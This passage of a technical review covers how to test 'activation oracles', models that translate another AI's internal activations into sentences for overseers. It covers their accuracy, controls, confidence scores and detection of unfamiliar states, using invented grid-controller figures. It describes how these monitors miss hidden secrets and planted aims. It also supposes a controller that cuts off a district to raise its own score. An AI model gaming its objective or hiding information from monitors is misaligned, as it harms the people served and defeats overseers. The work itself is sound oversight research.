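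Another test shows that it can be hard to tell whether a translator answered wrongly because it misread the activations or because they lacked the information. Karvonen and colleagues taught models invented facts about 100 fictional people, such as a favourite food, and gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only the person's name. Oracles for the open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with 5% without oracle training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. But the fine-tuned open models had not learned the facts reliably. They answered more than 80% of open questions correctly but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, which is close to guessing. Some of the facts may therefore have been missing from the activations. Training a probe on the same activations helps to settle such cases, because a probe that succeeds where the translator fails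 shows that the information was present.

The oracle also improved on most tests when Karvonen and colleagues replaced some of its training questions with word prediction, keeping the total at 400,000 examples. It improved further with the full million examples. A developer who has no data on a given emergency may therefore gain something from more varied data on other situations.

### The same oracles on models without planted secrets

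Fine-tuning may leave an unusually clear signal in a model's activations, which would make planted facts too easy to read. Karvonen and colleagues tried to weaken this signal by mixing ordinary conversations into the fine-tuning data. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the released oracles mostly on Qwen3 32B as it normally runs.

The most common problem was vagueness. Across 77 probes of the model's reasoning, a language-model judge rated 49.4% of the oracle's answers as generic. A typical one was that the model was unsure about its calculations, a description that would fit most mathematics problems. More specific answers were often made up. On a problem about how many ice cubes were left in a frying pan, the oracle's answer was that the model was thinking about eggs laid by hens.

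In another test, the model had to answer arithmetic problems without writing out any reasoning. The oracle read the activations just before each answer and had to predict the number. It answered "the number 10" for problems whose true answers were −8369, 909, 2408 and 138. Jakkli and colleagues note that the correct number might have ranked high among the oracle's other candidates, but they did not check this.

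The most informative test kept the words the same and changed the model's internal state. It used 25 pairs of problems, one complete and one missing a key fact, such as a swimming pool problem that gave either the length and width or only the area. The researchers took 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", from the model's reasoning on the complete problems and spliced them word for word into its reasoning on the incomplete ones. The oracle then read the model's activations over each phrase in both versions. It gave the same verdict for 53 of the 54 phrases. It reported missing information in 59% of the complete cases and 57% of the incomplete ones, and it never named the missing fact. When the model used its own words on the incomplete problems, the figure rose to 78%, so the wording seems to have affected the oracle more than the state did. The test assumes that the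 activations over the neutral phrases reflected the missing fact, an assumption that a probe could have checked.

The oracle did slightly better than chance on a test for sycophancy. Jakkli and colleagues used questions on which a hint about the user's opinion reliably changed the model's answer, although its written reasoning never mentioned the hint. Given the whole response, the oracle separated hinted from unhinted cases with an AUROC of 0.60. A probe reached 0.77, but it was tested on its own training data, so that figure is probably too high.

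The oracles had some success. When Jakkli and colleagues pushed the model's activations slightly toward the idea of a pirate, the oracle mentioned the sea and adventure before the text changed noticeably. On 15 questions about why the model was about to change course in its reasoning, the oracle chose the right explanation from four options 66% of the time, against 47% for a language model that received only the words at that point. It also predicted neighbouring words in the model's reasoning better than a language model given the same words. The pirate result supports the suspicion about planted facts, because fine-tuning may add a similar constant push to a model's activations.

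Jakkli and colleagues say they may have tested the oracles wrongly or on the wrong tasks, and they expect better training to fix many of the faults. The workshop version of their work, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, applies its negative conclusion only to the oracles released so far.

### How much of the failure came from the test

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) argues that some of these results underrate the oracles. (Karvonen co-wrote the paper, and Nanda worked on both it and the critique.) The paper found that oracles built on Qwen models tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question. On its own sycophancy test, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time, but the strength of its "Yes" relative to its "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83, so the oracle had picked up a difference that its answers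 did not show.

This can't fully explain the earlier result, because the 0.60 was already an AUROC. The small sample may explain more. Jakkli and colleagues describe a set of ten cases with the hint and ten without. If the score comes from those 20 cases, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.35 to 0.85, which includes both chance performance (0.5) and the score that Bauer and colleagues measured.

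A translator's accuracy also depends on how many activations it receives. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why a model was about to change course in its reasoning. The oracle's answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it received activations from only the last token, and 2.10 when it received them from the last 50 tokens. The second score was better than the model's own when it was given the full text. An evaluator should therefore test the translator with the same span of activations it will receive in use.

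Bauer and colleagues also retrained the oracle. The largest gain came from training it on new questions about what the model would write next, chosen to be hard to answer from the text so far. Together, the changes raised the average score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The new oracles gave more specific answers and invented them less often, but they still hallucinate frequently.

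### Finding out whether the translator reads the activations

A translator can guess from general knowledge, or it can recover the policy's input from the activations and draw its own conclusion. Researchers call the second method *text inversion* when the input is text. Neither method helps an overseer who already has the input.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, by Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, provides the earlier evidence that activations may add no information beyond the input. It used questions about simple facts, such as the currency of a country named in the input. With Llama 3.1 8B, a LatentQA decoder reading the activations and the ordinary model reading only the input both averaged 64%. With Ministral 8B, reading the input did better, by 68% to 61%. Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to rebuild the input from the activations.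 Answers based on the rebuilt text alone matched the decoder on several kinds of fact, so the activations still contained much of the input.

To separate the translator's knowledge from the policy's, Li and colleagues taught a policy about fictional people, in the experiment that Karvonen and colleagues later adapted. When the people's attributes fitted the stereotypes attached to their names, the translator got 72% of countries of origin right. After the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, it got 3% right, and its answers fitted the original stereotypes better than what the policy had learned. When the people and their attributes were pure fantasy, it scored zero on every question.

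They also reversed the test by teaching the fantasy facts to the translator and having it read a model that had never learned them. A faithful translator would have scored zero, since there was nothing to read, but this one named 12% of the countries and 45% of the favourite foods. A grid translator trained on incident reports could fail in the same way, naming the cause that engineers found afterwards even though the controller never represented it.

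Several controls can catch these problems:

- **Remove the activations.** If the translator does as well without them, its score is no evidence that it reads them. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle whether a model was hiding facts about three topics censored in China. It recognised the censorship in 7 of 9 checks without activations and 5 of 9 with them. The oracle was itself a fine-tuned Qwen model and already knew the facts.
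- **Swap in activations from another state.** A translator may behave strangely when it gets no activations at all, so a lower score in that condition doesn't prove that it normally reads them. Real activations from an unrelated state are a fairer comparison, and the answer should change with them.
- **Give a language model the input alone.** This measures how much an overseer could learn without a translator.
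- **Keep the text and change the state.** Bauer and colleagues include such a test in their set and consider it one of the cleanest.

Editing the policy's earlier reasoning is a weaker version of the last control. Jakkli and colleagues introduced a different mistake into 15 pieces of reasoning without changing the words under the probe. The oracle correctly updated its explanation in 8 cases, but each time it repeated a word from just before the probe. It could have recovered that word from the activations without detecting why the model changed course.

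For policies that reason in text, a baseline that sees only the input may be the hardest to beat. Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the same task with the preceding text in place of the activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They ran this only once and do not treat it as strong evidence. They say that if the result held up, oracles would be no better than a text reader as monitors, but would still be useful for examining what a particular activation contains.

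The translator's design can also make errors easier to trace. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) splits the job between two models. The first rebuilds the text from a single activation without access to the question, and the second answers the question from the rebuilt text. If an answer is wrong, the evaluator can check whether the rebuilt text lacked the information or the second model made the mistake. On clinical summaries, which were outside the training data, this system invented patient names far less often than translators trained to answer questions directly. But a system trained to rebuild its input will mostly report that input, so it is better suited to questions about what the policy registered than about what it intends.

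### Reporting the grid results

Suppose the grid's developers test 300 simulated cases in each of four categories. They add 300 matched cases in which the situation looks similar but the condition is absent, because a translator that reported an attack in every state would otherwise score 100% on attacks. They also give the sensor readings to a language model without activations. All the figures are invented:

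| Category | Translator correct, condition present | Translator correct, condition absent | Language model with readings only, condition present |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker feeds false readings | 9% | 98% | 6% |
| The controller cuts off a district to improve its own score | 45% | 97% | 4% |
| Power swings build up slowly | 90% | 96% | 71% |
| Two substations send the wrong time stamps | 96% | 95% | 94% |

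The translator's average accuracy over the four conditions is 60%, the figure assumed for critical states from the start, but its accuracy on each condition is very different from that average. On false readings, the translator is almost useless and hardly better than the language model. On the controller's own score, it is wrong more often than right, but it clearly gets some information from the activations, so better training might help. It scores highest on wrong time stamps, where it is least needed because a check of the readings catches nearly as many of them. Even there, 12 errors in 300 cases mean that the true error rate could be about 6%.

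### Retraining without spoiling the test

Adding the failed cases to the training data can backfire, as Bersia and Gaintseva found with models that hid a secret word. For models that had learned only to give hints, an oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time. The rate fell to 71% for oracles trained on a model that hid a different word, and to 35% for oracles trained on a model that hid the same word. Simple classifiers could still recover the word from the oracles' activations, so the information was present in the oracles but missing from their answers.

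Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found the same pattern in small models fine-tuned to favour Italian food or to fixate on military submarines. An oracle trained on an Italian-food model often missed that preference in related models, while one trained on a submarine model detected it. They suggest, as an unproven intuition, that the first oracle learned to ignore the preference because it was present throughout the training data but no correct answer depended on it.

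If they are right, the wording of the new training questions matters as much as the new states. If the developers add 5,000 states with slow power swings but ask only about the load on each line, the translator could learn to ignore the swings. The developers should also ask whether swings are building up, and include matched states in which the answer is no. When Bauer and colleagues trained on one task at a time, the oracle forgot the others, so they recommend drawing at least 10% of the data at every stage from other tasks.

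After retraining, a better score on the failed categories shows that the translator has learned those categories, but not how it will handle an emergency that nobody foresaw. Only a category left out of training can provide evidence of that. The developers could train on false readings, the controller's score and time stamps, and keep every case of slow power swings for the test. They must also keep near-copies out of training, such as swings across 39 substations instead of 40. If they then use the test result to choose between two versions of the translator, the category has influenced the design, and they need another one for the final test.

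Passing tests on unseen categories is only limited evidence that a method will work on other kinds of emergency. Suppose developers train five translators, each with a different one of five categories left out of its training data, and every translator passes on the category left out. If those five categories were a random sample of all kinds of emergency, the method could still fail on up to 45% of the other kinds, at 95% confidence. Testing more cases from the same five categories would not lower that figure, because it depends on the number of categories tested.

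### Robots, vehicles and games

Very few comparable tests exist for robot, driving or game-playing policies. The search-and-rescue experiments come closest, but their translator read behaviour rather than activations. The chess system read activations, but its tests measured chess performance, and the OpenVLA probes produced no sentences. None of these studies combines a translator that reads activations, a known internal state and an unseen category of emergency, so error rates from language models are the nearest available guide for a grid or a robot.

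They may be a poor guide, because most of those translators began as copies of the model they read. In the study by Li and colleagues, a decoder built on Llama read Llama's activations with 41% to 84% accuracy on the six kinds of fact, while one built on Ministral scored between 0% and 20%. A mismatch doesn't always reduce accuracy, though. When Zhao and colleagues added a trained adapter between the two models, a version built on the small Qwen3 4B read Llama's activations slightly better than one built on Llama. Both studies paired language models, which have learned about much the same world from much the same kind of text.

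The controls also need adapting. If a robot policy has memory, an evaluator can keep the latest camera image fixed and change what happened earlier. This is equivalent to keeping the text fixed and changing the internal state. The control is impossible for a policy without memory, which always computes the same internal state from the same input. The evaluator can instead feed identical inputs to two versions of the policy, one with a planted aim. If a translator gives the same explanation for a normal grid controller and one trained to sacrifice district B, it is describing their shared sensor readings rather than their internal states.

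## Getting a confidence score from the translator

An overseer who knows that the grid translator is right on 60% of critical states still has to decide whether to trust each sentence. A confidence score for each sentence could help separate the reliable translations from the doubtful ones. Activation oracles don't supply such a score unprompted, and their answers are equally fluent whether they are clear readings or guesses. Developers therefore have to get a score another way and then check how reliable it is.

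### Calibration and ranking

A score is calibrated if translations that score 0.8 are right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other value. To measure how far a score falls short, an evaluator sorts the test cases into bins by score (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and computes the expected calibration error, or ECE:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|$$

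Here $n_b$ of the $n$ cases fall in bin $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of them that are correct, and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average score. The best possible value is zero.

A perfectly calibrated score can still be useless to an overseer who needs to tell correct translations from wrong ones. Suppose the grid translator is right on 60 of 100 emergencies and gives every translation a score of 0.6. The ECE is zero, but the AUROC is 0.5, because every correct translation ties with every wrong one.

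Now suppose the correct translations all score 0.99 and the wrong ones all score 0.98. The AUROC is a perfect 1, but the average score is 0.986 and only 60% of the translations are right, so the ECE is 0.386. An overseer who took 0.98 as the probability that a translation is correct would accept all 40 mistranslations.

Poor calibration is the easier fault to repair. A developer with some labelled cases can fit a function that maps raw scores to observed accuracy. If the function always increases, the scores stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested this kind of rescaling on ordinary language models. It cut the ECE of stated confidence to between 0.005 and 0.032, but stated confidence still had a lower AUROC than another measure.

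The Brier score reflects both concerns. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct translation and 0 for a wrong one. The constant score of 0.6 gets 0.24, the scores of 0.98 and 0.99 get 0.38, and a perfect score gets 0. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) gives priority to measures of this kind over ECE, partly because ECE depends on the choice of bins and partly because a constant score can look good on ECE just by matching the average accuracy.

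### Five scores for the same oracle

The most direct evidence on translators comes from *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026), which tested oracles on Taboo, the secret-word test that Karvonen and colleagues had used. The test cases combined 20 secret words, 100 prompts to the language model hiding the word and 3 wordings of the question to the oracle, for a total of 6,000 cases per method and oracle. The oracle received activations from the last ten tokens of the prompt but none of the prompt's text.

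They compared five ways of getting a score $c$:

- *Answer probability.* The oracle answers once, and the score is the probability it assigned to the tokens $x_t$ of its answer word: $c = \prod_t p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$.
- *Agreement.* The oracle answers the same question $k = 20$ times with some randomness. The most frequent word $\hat a$ becomes the answer, and its share is the score: $c = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat a]$.
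- *Written number.* After answering, the oracle writes a number $r$ from 0 to 100 for its confidence: $c = r/100$.
- *Scored labels.* The oracle has to describe its confidence with one of five labels, from "very low" to "very high". The researchers ignore which label it would write and compute the log probability $\ell_j$ of each one. In the version reported here, the score is the share that goes to "very high": $c = e^{\ell_5}/\sum_{j=1}^{5} e^{\ell_j}$.
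- *Forced choice.* The researchers compute the log probability $S(w)$ of each of the 20 candidate words. The highest becomes the answer, and its share is the score: $c = \max_w e^{S(w)}/\sum_{w'} e^{S(w')}$.

Each cell below gives the AUROC, then the ECE:

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 0.940 / 0.078 | 0.936 / 0.080 | 0.922 / 0.090 | 0.959 / 0.131 |
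| Agreement | 0.829 / 0.057 | 0.851 / 0.147 | 0.724 / 0.177 | 0.887 / 0.134 |
| Answer probability | 0.840 / 0.255 | 0.835 / 0.131 | 0.666 / 0.037 | 0.905 / 0.151 |
| Scored labels | 0.812 / 0.425 | 0.778 / 0.069 | 0.635 / 0.181 | 0.813 / 0.088 |
| Written number | 0.516 / 0.582 | 0.404 / 0.753 | 0.500 / 0.783 | 0.531 / 0.562 |

Forced choice ranked answers best on every oracle. It also raised accuracy from 41% to 65% on Qwen3-8B and from 22% to 59% on Gemma-2-9B. Almost all the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words. They were either generic, such as "secret" or "password", or blank. Forced choice recovered the right word in 32% to 48% of these cases. The oracle had picked up something about the word, but generic answers had taken most of the probability.

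The written number was useless as a confidence score. On Gemma-2-9B, the oracle wrote "100" almost every time but was right only 22% of the time, which accounts for its ECE of 0.78. On Qwen3.6-27B, wrong answers tended to come with higher numbers than correct ones, so the AUROC fell below 0.5. In one pair of samples from a model hiding the word "blue", the oracle wrote 100% after both a correct answer and a wrong one, while agreement gave the correct answer 75% and the wrong one 10%.

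Stated confidence isn't always this bad. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked the ordinary Gemma 3 27B to choose a confidence class for its answers to factual questions, and obtained an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.12. When they transplanted activations from just after a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence case, the reported confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. So this model has an internal estimate of how good its answer is, and it can report that estimate. An oracle built on the same model reached an AUROC of only 0.531 when it wrote its confidence as a number. The tasks and formats differ too much for a strict comparison, but the contrast suggests that the weakness lies in how oracles report confidence. Torrielli and colleagues suspect the cause is chat models' tendency to state high confidence whatever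 the activations contain. Scoring the labels recovered some signal from the same oracles, even though "very high" was the most likely label in nearly every case.

### Tuning the agreement score

Agreement measures how often the translator repeats itself, which may differ from how often it is right. Developers can bring the two closer by changing the *temperature*, which controls how randomly the translator chooses words. At a temperature of 0.3, the Qwen3-8B oracle repeated itself too often and the ECE was 0.334. The ECE was 0.057 at a temperature of 1.0, the setting used in the table.

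Torrielli and colleagues propose choosing the temperature at which average agreement matches accuracy on a few labelled cases. Five labelled secret words were enough to come close to the best setting. However, the procedure has a drawback that ECE doesn't measure. On Qwen3.6-27B, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 2.0 cut the ECE from 0.147 to 0.077 but also lowered the AUROC from 0.851 to 0.770 and the accuracy from 23% to 17%. The lower temperature is better for a developer who wants the overseer to check the most doubtful translations first.

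Sampling twenty answers also takes twenty times as much compute as sampling one, which matters when a controller acts every few seconds. Ten gave most of the benefit. Three were too few, partly because the most common of three answers always makes up at least a third of them, however uncertain the translator is. With enough labelled cases to rescale it, the answer probability works about as well as agreement and needs only one answer.

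### From repeated words to repeated sentences

Suppose the overseer asks the grid translator which line the controller is treating as faulty. Of 20 sampled answers, 12 are "line 9", 5 are "line 7", 2 are "no line" and 1 is "line 3". The answer is line 9, with an agreement score of $12/20 = 0.6$. Another 20 samples would give a different score. From these 20 samples, the share of "line 9" among unlimited samples could plausibly be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.81.

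Full sentences need an extra step. "Line 9 has a fault" and "The controller has detected a failure on the ninth line" mean the same thing but share few words. If all 20 samples were worded differently, a count of identical sentences would give an agreement of 0.05. *Semantic entropy* groups the sentences by meaning before measuring how widely they spread. As *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes the method, a model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another compares the samples, and two sentences share a group only if each implies the other. If group $g$ holds a share $p_g$ of the samples, the semantic entropy is

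$$H = -\sum_{g} p_g \ln p_g$$

For groups of 12, 5, 2 and 1, $H$ is 1.03. It is 0 when all the samples agree and $\ln 20 \approx 3.00$ when no two do. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides $H$ by its maximum so that scores from different numbers of samples are comparable, which gives 0.34 here. A higher value means more doubt, the opposite of a confidence score. The value is not a probability of being right, and a developer who needs one must fit the value to labelled cases.

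Requiring implication in both directions separates vague sentences from specific ones. "Line 9 has a fault" implies "a line has a fault", but the reverse doesn't hold, so they fall into different groups. However, the entropy doesn't penalise a translator that is always vague. If all 20 samples mean that the controller is responding to unusual load, the entropy is zero and the overseer has learned almost nothing.

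A long translation can also mix a reliable claim with a doubtful one. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) scores each claim separately by sorting the samples into those that support it, contradict it or do neither, then calculating the entropy across the three groups. In the translation "Line 9 has a fault, and the controller will cut off district B," the claim about the fault has an entropy of 0.20 if 19 of 20 samples support it and one doesn't mention it. If 8 samples support the plan for district B, 7 contradict it and 5 don't mention it, the entropy is 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10. The overseer could then act on the fault and look for other evidence about the plan. Developers should also check whether the samples support or contradict a claim, because the entropy is zero even when every sample contradicts it.

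### Confidence in a novel state

In the secret-word experiments, the right answer was one of 20 ordinary words and always appeared on the list. A novel state can make each method less reliable in a different way.

Forced choice fails when the correct description isn't on the list. Suppose an attacker is feeding false readings to the grid controller and the controller's internal state encodes the deception, but the developers' list contains only a fault on line 7, a fault on line 9 and routine balancing. The translator assigns these probabilities of 0.0004, 0.0001 and 0.00005. All three are extremely unlikely, but forced choice divides each probability by their total and so reports a fault on line 7 with a confidence of 0.73.

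A low total doesn't show that the correct answer is missing from the list. In the secret-word test, the oracles often preferred a generic word to all 20 candidates, even though the correct one was among them. Adding "none of these" to the list may help. Developers can check by deleting the correct entry from a set of test cases and seeing whether the score falls. Forced choice is safest when the list includes every possible answer, as when the question is which of the grid's breakers the controller is about to open.

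Agreement between samples fails as a confidence score when the translator has a strong wrong default. In the example of the fault mistaken for routine balancing, the translator still gave the wrong explanation a 91% probability after weak evidence from the activations. About 18 of 20 samples would then report routine balancing, with a 15% chance that all 20 would. Drawing more samples would only measure the same bias more precisely. Repeated samples from the oracle that gave Jakkli and colleagues "the number 10" for problem after problem might well have agreed on each problem too.

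Tests on ordinary language models confirm the weakness. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied semantic entropy to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for correct ones, and the AUROC was only 0.58, while probes on the models' activations reached 0.77 to 0.92. The test used just five samples per question. More samples might improve the result, but they could not reveal an error that the model makes every time. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) points out that Farquhar and colleagues, who developed semantic entropy, treated confidently wrong answers as a separate problem.

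Bersia and Gaintseva measured the same problem in activation oracles. They computed the entropy of the oracle's probabilities over the next word at the point where it names the secret word. Some of the models had learned to refuse requests for the word. When these models faced attempts to extract it, an oracle trained on the original model had an average entropy of 5.7, while oracles trained on word-hiding models had 0.2. The oracles trained on word-hiding models were far more certain but not reliably better at naming the word. For models that gave hints, entropy rose in some conditions and fell in others, even though the oracles had become much worse at naming the word they were trained around. Bersia and Gaintseva conclude that an auditor who relied on entropy would have had no dependable warning.

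*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* suggests that the probabilities of individual tokens could catch some errors that repeat in every sample. This can work at a low temperature, where an answer with a probability of only 0.4 may still appear in every sample. But at a temperature of 1, an answer that appears in all 20 samples almost certainly has a high probability, and a low probability for one sentence may only mean that the answer can be worded in many ways.

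### Recalibration when conditions change

Fitting scores to labelled cases fixes calibration for cases like those used in the fitting. Torrielli and colleagues tested what happens beyond them. One method, Platt scaling, replaces a score $c$ with

$$c' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha\,\text{logit}(c)+\beta)}}, \qquad \text{logit}(c)=\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

and chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to fit the labelled cases. When the researchers fitted it on a random half of the Qwen3-8B cases and tested it on the other half, even the written number ended up with an ECE of 0.009. Its AUROC had been 0.516, so this was close to the constant score of 0.6 in practice: well calibrated and nearly useless.

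They then fitted Platt scaling on 10 of the secret words and tested it on the other 10. For agreement, it raised the ECE on Qwen3-8B from 0.061 to 0.094 but lowered it on the other three oracles, for example from 0.145 to 0.012 on Qwen3.6-27B. So fitted scores sometimes transfer to new words, but a developer can't count on it. One reason is that some words are much harder than others. The Qwen3-8B oracle found "moon" in 83% of cases and "rock" in 12%. The result also comes from a single random split of the words, and all 20 are everyday nouns, verbs and colours, which are much more alike than a normal morning and an attack on the grid.

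According to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that machine learning models become less well calibrated when the data change, even where accuracy partly holds up. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found an exception among newer image classifiers. It tested six models on photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, of the kind a faulty camera might produce, at five levels of severity. The raw scores of the three newest models became better calibrated as corruption increased. These models were underconfident on normal images, and corruption raised their confidence relative to their accuracy, which partly corrected the underconfidence.

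Recalibration removed this safety margin. On normal images, it cut the ECE of one new model, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016. But it raised the ECE of another, EVA, by 0.018 at the second-highest level of corruption and by 0.034 at the highest. A grid translator could behave the same way. If its raw scores are too low on ordinary states, recalibrating them on those states makes them more accurate there but may make them overconfident in an emergency.

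Results for language models are similarly mixed. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fitted confidence scores using agreement between answers instead of correct labels. When the language of the questions changed, its method had an ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. But one variant that worked well on familiar data did worse than raw token probabilities when moved from one set of mathematics problems to another.

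Reweighting the labelled cases to resemble the new conditions can sometimes help. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, this works only if the labelled cases cover the new conditions and a given input is as likely to have a given label under the new conditions as among the labelled cases. By definition, the labelled cases don't cover a novel state.

### Averages hide rare states again

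ECE hides rare failures just as overall accuracy does. If every translation from the grid translator had a confidence score of 0.99, the overall ECE would be about 0.00004, but the ECE on critical states alone would be 0.39.

AUROC can be misleading because a score can have a high AUROC overall without separating correct translations from incorrect ones within any category. The grid translator was right 9%, 45%, 90% and 96% of the time in the four simulated categories, which had 300 cases each. Suppose every translation's score is just the accuracy for its category, so 0.09 for every attack, 0.45 for every case in which the controller serves its own score, and so on. Over all 1,200 cases the ECE is zero and the AUROC is 0.90. Within each category the AUROC is 0.5, so the score can't be used to pick out the 27 correct translations among the 300 attacks.

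Such a score is still useful if it depends on a category that can be detected from the activations, since the overseer then knows to distrust every translation made during an attack. But it may fail on a fifth category, because it reflects only how hard the other four are. The secret-word results may partly reflect the same effect, given how much accuracy varied between words. Evaluators should report ECE and AUROC within each category as well as overall, and include a category not used to fit the score.

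### Keeping only the answers that agree

Even an imperfect score can help discard doubtful answers. Bauer and colleagues took ten samples for each secret-word question and kept an answer only if at least eight agreed. Without the filter, 46.6% of answers were correct. The filter kept 19.4% of the answers, and 94.3% of those were correct.

In a set of 1,000 questions, that means 194 answers pass the filter, and only 11 of them are wrong. The other 806 fail, including about 283 that were correct. This works very well for a researcher looking for leads, but a monitor that must report on every state needs another procedure for the 806, and the right threshold depends on the resources that procedure requires. The 94.3% accuracy also doesn't carry over to a novel state with a misleading default, because ten samples that repeat the default would easily pass the filter.

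The same researchers also tried to make the oracle's first answer more reliable. Alongside the new training questions, they supplied activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one and added them to the oracle's own activations at double the strength. Doubling the strength raised the share of answers free of invention, on their combined measure, from 79% to 85%. They also found that invention fell roughly in proportion to the number of token positions the oracle received. These changes reduce errors, but the oracle still needs a way to flag those that remain.

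### Training for calibration

A developer could instead train the translator to report its own confidence. Jakkli and colleagues listed the lack of calibration training as one of the fixable causes of the oracles' problems. Torrielli and colleagues see such training as a complement to their own methods, which need no retraining.

The Brier score provides a suitable training signal. Suppose the translator has a chance $p$ of being right and reports a confidence $c$. Its expected penalty is

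$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2$$

which is lowest when $c = p$. Overstating or understating confidence both increase the penalty, so the translator does best by reporting its actual chance of being right.

The signal requires knowing which answers are correct. Bauer and colleagues had trouble with this when they tried to improve oracles with further training. They first taught an oracle to prefer the better of two answers, but it often collapsed into repetitive output. They then rewarded answers that were specific, were not obviously wrong, and changed when the activations were swapped, which improved some test results and worsened others. In both cases they struggled to get a language-model judge to tell good answers from bad. Training on planted facts would not require a judge.

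The training questions should also include some that the activations cannot answer. Bauer and colleagues suspect that the LatentQA examples teach oracles to guess, because many require a definite answer about details that may be hard to retrieve from the activations. Developers of the grid translator could ask it about faults that the controller has not registered and reward low confidence in any specific answer. They should also swap in activations from other states and check that the confidence changes. If it doesn't, the translator may have learned only which questions are usually easy.

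There is some evidence that calibration learned in training carries over to new material, at least in language models that answer ordinary questions. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state calibrated confidence before and after reasoning about mathematics problems. Calibration also improved on science questions and general trivia, although it remained imperfect. The paper treats a third question set, SimpleQA, as a more extreme shift from the training problems that needs separate interpretation.

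Because emergencies are rare, they affect the average Brier penalty as little as they affect the translator's original loss. Training on that penalty would therefore do almost nothing to lower the confidence the translator reports in an emergency. Developers have to add simulated emergencies to the training set, far more than occur naturally, and hold out one kind to test whether confidence falls there too.

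## Detecting that a state is unfamiliar

Developers can also examine the internal state directly. A *familiarity score* measures how closely a state resembles the translator's training data. Because the score doesn't depend on the translation, it can flag an unfamiliar state even when all 20 sampled translations give the same wrong explanation.

### Familiarity and confidence

A translator can be confident about an unfamiliar state and unsure about a familiar one. All four combinations can occur in the grid:

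| | Translator confident | Translator unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **State familiar** | Line 7 is overloaded, as on most hot afternoons | Lines 7 and 9 carry equal loads, and the controller favours neither |
| **State unfamiliar** | The controller has detected false readings, but the translator reports routine balancing | Power swings build up across 40 substations, and every sampled sentence is different |

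A confidence score flags both cases in the right-hand column but misses the false readings, which only a familiarity score might catch.

Image classifiers show the same mismatches. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell cars from trucks and then showed it dogs, which it confidently labelled as trucks. Other classifiers were unsure about photographs containing several objects, although these came from the same collection as their training data. Scores based on the classifiers' confidence separated such photographs from out-of-distribution ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

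A familiarity score doesn't measure whether the translation is correct, because a translator can get some unfamiliar states right and some familiar ones wrong.

### Computing the score

Every method starts from a reference set of the policy's activations on the translator's training states. A set built from the policy's own training data would instead show what is familiar to the policy, which may be unfamiliar to the translator. For example, the grid controller may have trained on thousands of simulated storms that the translator never received.

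The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an activation $h$ lies from the average of the reference set, relative to how much the set normally varies. If the states fall into groups, such as routine balancing and line faults, the developer computes an average $\mu_c$ for each group and takes the distance to the nearest one:

$$d(h) = \min_c \sqrt{(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)}$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. Suppose two numbers track the loads on parallel lines, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.99. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both at a straight-line distance of 2.8 from the average. The Mahalanobis distance is 2.0 for the first point and 28 for the second, because the loads almost never move in opposite directions. For activations of 4,096 numbers, inverting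 $\Sigma$ requires more than 4,096 reference states, so a developer with fewer has to reduce the number of dimensions first.

A *nearest-neighbour* score uses the average distance to the $k$ closest reference activations, $h_{(1)}$ to $h_{(k)}$:

$$d_k(h) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert h - h_{(i)} \rVert$$

This works better when the reference set has an irregular shape. If summer and winter states form two separate clusters, a point halfway between them is close to the overall average but far from every real example. It requires storing the reference activations, and a million activations of 4,096 numbers take up about 16 gigabytes.

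A *density model* estimates how probable each activation is among the reference states, and the score is $-\log p(h)$. The Mahalanobis distance corresponds to a simple density model in which every group is a bell-shaped cloud. More flexible models are trained to turn random noise into realistic activations. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, logpZO, which runs this process backwards to find the noise that would have produced $h$ and uses the squared length of that noise as the score.

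Developers can also train several translators with different random starting points and measure how much they disagree. For a question with a fixed list of answers, let $p_m$ be translator $m$'s probabilities, $\bar p$ their average over all $M$ translators, and $H$ the entropy. The disagreement is

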